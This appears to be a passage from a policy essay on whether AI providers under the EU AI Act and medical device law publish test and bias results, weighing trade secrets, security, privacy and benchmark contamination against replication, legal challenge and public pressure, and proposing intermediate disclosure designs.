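Medical software shows how much companies publish when the law mostly lets them decide. *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (Van Leeuwen et al., 2021) reviews studies of 100 CE-marked products that analyse medical images. The review found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Only 18 had evidence beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, for example on whether the software changed doctors' decisions.

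Fehr and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider range of information in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*. They searched the makers' websites, scientific articles and the EU's medical device database for answers to 55 questions about each of 14 CE-marked radiology products in the second-highest risk class. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. Information about training data and about limits on using the software for particular groups of patients was often missing. The sample is small, and the researchers wrote the questions themselves.

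Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2021 review with evidence published up to March 2023:

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Studies independent of the manufacturer | 49% | 45% |

This is a clear improvement, although about 59 products still had no published evidence, almost as many as in 2020. Part of the increase may reflect the time researchers need to study a product and publish the results. The small fall in independent studies was not statistically significant.

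These figures show that a hospital could not assume it would find independent evidence for a CE-marked product. They do not show that the products were unsafe or that notified bodies saw too little evidence, since a manufacturer can submit a good study for assessment without publishing it. The AI Act's database will not make independent evidence easier to find for most medical AI, because it covers only listed uses.

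### Reasons for keeping tests closed

Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason for secrecy. It is a good reason to withhold source code and detailed descriptions of training data, which a competitor could use to copy the product. It is a much weaker reason to withhold test results, because a competitor that learns that a CV-screening tool passed 75% of qualified applicants in group B does not learn how to build the tool. The provider might lose customers over the figure, but buyers ought to know it.

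Medicines provide a useful comparison. The European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports on new drugs after it has decided whether to recommend them, and blacks out commercially confidential parts. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the agency's release of such reports and refused to presume that they were entirely confidential. But software companies often have less protection from copying than drug companies, many of which hold patents and temporary exclusive rights.

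Security is a strong argument for withholding details that someone could exploit, such as which disguises fool the stadium cameras, but it does not justify withholding false alarm rates. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for 189 face-recognition algorithms, naming the developers. Many of the algorithms had false match rates that differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. NIST did not have to release the images or explain how to evade the algorithms.

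Data protection law is a reason not to publish test CVs or patients' photographs, because they are hard to anonymise fully. Overall results rarely identify anyone, but results for small groups can. If a provider reports that the tool rejected both applicants who use wheelchairs, people who know the applicants may recognise them. The provider could avoid this by leaving out figures for very small groups, but it should then state that it has no reliable evidence about them.

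The argument that publicity would make providers less candid with supervisors is harder to test. A company in a regulatory sandbox may hide a weakness if it expects its customers to read about it. Norway's data protection authority publishes the final reports on its sandbox projects and still had far more applicants than places. Publicity therefore did not deter everyone, but participants may still have concealed weaknesses. The argument is weaker outside sandboxes, where the provider must give authorities correct information or risk a fine.

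Publishing a test can spoil it, because developers can train their systems on the answers. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test of language models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. The researchers kept the new problems private so that developers could not train on them. This is a reason to keep test questions secret, but not to withhold the scores or the method.

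### Reasons for opening them

Independent replication can reveal errors that a provider missed. Wong and colleagues (2021) used data from about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan to test a widely used American tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the tool scored 0.63, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

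Reading the developer's documents would probably not have revealed this. The researchers needed the tool's predictions and the patients' records, which their hospital had. So for replication, access to the system matters more than access to the documents. Employers could do the same with hiring tools, since they know whom the tool rejected and can have experienced recruiters reassess those applicants. The AI Act doesn't require this, and a provider might try to use its sales contract to forbid employers from publishing the results.

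A second reason is that people can't challenge a provider's bias testing if they can't see it. As Napolitano points out, nobody has a right to know in advance which measure of fairness a provider chose, what biases it found or what gap it considers acceptable. The "bias profile" in the draft standard would not change this, because only the provider and the authorities would see it.

Published test results could help a rejected job applicant in court. Under EU discrimination law, a claimant first has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it. In the 2012 Meister case, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or why. But it allowed courts to count a complete refusal to provide information against the employer. Published pass rates of 75% for one group and 85% for another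 would give an applicant much stronger evidence to start with. They would not decide the case, because the employer might have used different settings or corrected the tool's mistakes.

Publicity can also press companies to improve. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of software by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. It was wrong for 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that new versions by the same companies were wrong for 2% to 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23%. The three companies might have improved anyway, and nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, but the contrast suggests that being named made a difference.

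Both tests relied on services that anyone could buy, but a rejected applicant or a university usually cannot buy access to a hiring tool on the same terms as an employer.

Openness also helps other providers learn. If one company discloses that its tool misreads career breaks, others could check theirs for the same fault. The European Commission's 2025 draft rules would have required sandbox authorities to publish useful benchmarks and testing tools developed in sandboxes, unless this infringed intellectual property rights. Providers could then have shared testing methods without exposing any one company's failures.

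Published results would also make weak assessments easier to find. Suppose 30 CV tools reported their recall for the same groups, and 12 reported figures between 80% and 81%. Researchers would suspect that some providers had adjusted their samples until they reached 80%. At present, each provider can choose a different metric, so outsiders will struggle to compare the accuracy figures in the database. Publication may also tempt providers to choose easier tests. It works best when providers use a common method, which the Act does not yet provide.

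### Designs between secrecy and full publication

The arguments for secrecy mostly concern code, personal data and test questions, while many of the benefits of openness come from publishing results. Several designs make use of this difference:

| Design | What outsiders would get | Position under current law |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Test method, sample sizes, thresholds and results for each group | Voluntary |
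| Delayed release | Fuller reports after a fixed period or when the system is withdrawn | Voluntary |
| Vetted researcher access | Confidential access for approved researchers, who publish their findings | No right under the AI Act; possible by contract |
| Public exit report | An authority's account of a sandbox project | Allowed if provider and authority agree |

Publishing a summary would be the simplest improvement. Medical device law already requires one for implants and other devices in the highest risk class, and a notified body must check it. A provider of a CV tool can publish one voluntarily, and its database entry has an optional field for a link to more information. But the bias audits in New York suggest that companies with good results are more likely to publish voluntarily.

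The Commission cannot add a field for test results to the database, because the Act gives it no power to amend Annex VIII. But it can change what the declaration of conformity must contain if technical progress makes new elements necessary, and providers must upload the declaration to the database. The Commission could therefore try to require a short summary of tests in the declaration. A provider might object that this has more to do with transparency than with technical progress, and a court could well agree, so a new law would be safer.

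Delaying the release of information about a test would protect the test while developers can still exploit it, and might ease providers' worries about competitors. But the information would come too late for most rejected applicants, and by then the provider may have deleted some of the evidence, such as the ethnic labels used in bias tests. A country that wanted this delay would need to require someone to keep the evidence.

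Vetted access could let researchers repeat tests without everything becoming public. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows researchers approved by a national authority to obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society. This could help them study an AI system that selects job advertisements on a large social network, but not an ordinary CV-screening tool.

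Any similar scheme under the AI Act would have to comply with Article 4a's ban on sharing the sensitive data used for bias tests. The provider could run the researchers' analysis itself and give them only the totals, as it could for notified bodies. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to help it monitor the systems it supervises, but they see evidence on its behalf and Article 78 binds them to confidentiality.

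A sandbox exit report can be published only if the provider and the authority both "explicitly agree", so a provider with a bad report can refuse. The Act does not say whether an authority could make this agreement a condition for entering its sandbox. The authority publishes its annual report on the sandbox, or at least an extract. The short public summary of an Article 59 project covers only the project's objectives and expected results.

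The Commission's draft rules contained two provisions on publishing exit reports or their main findings. In March 2026, the EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* asked how the two related, and whether the second applied only when a participant refused to publish the full report. That reading would be a reasonable compromise. An authority could report that a CV-screening tool wrongly rejected people with career breaks and explain how the provider corrected this, without naming the company or revealing its code. Other providers could then test for the same problem. But if a small national sandbox had only one hiring tool, readers might guess the company.
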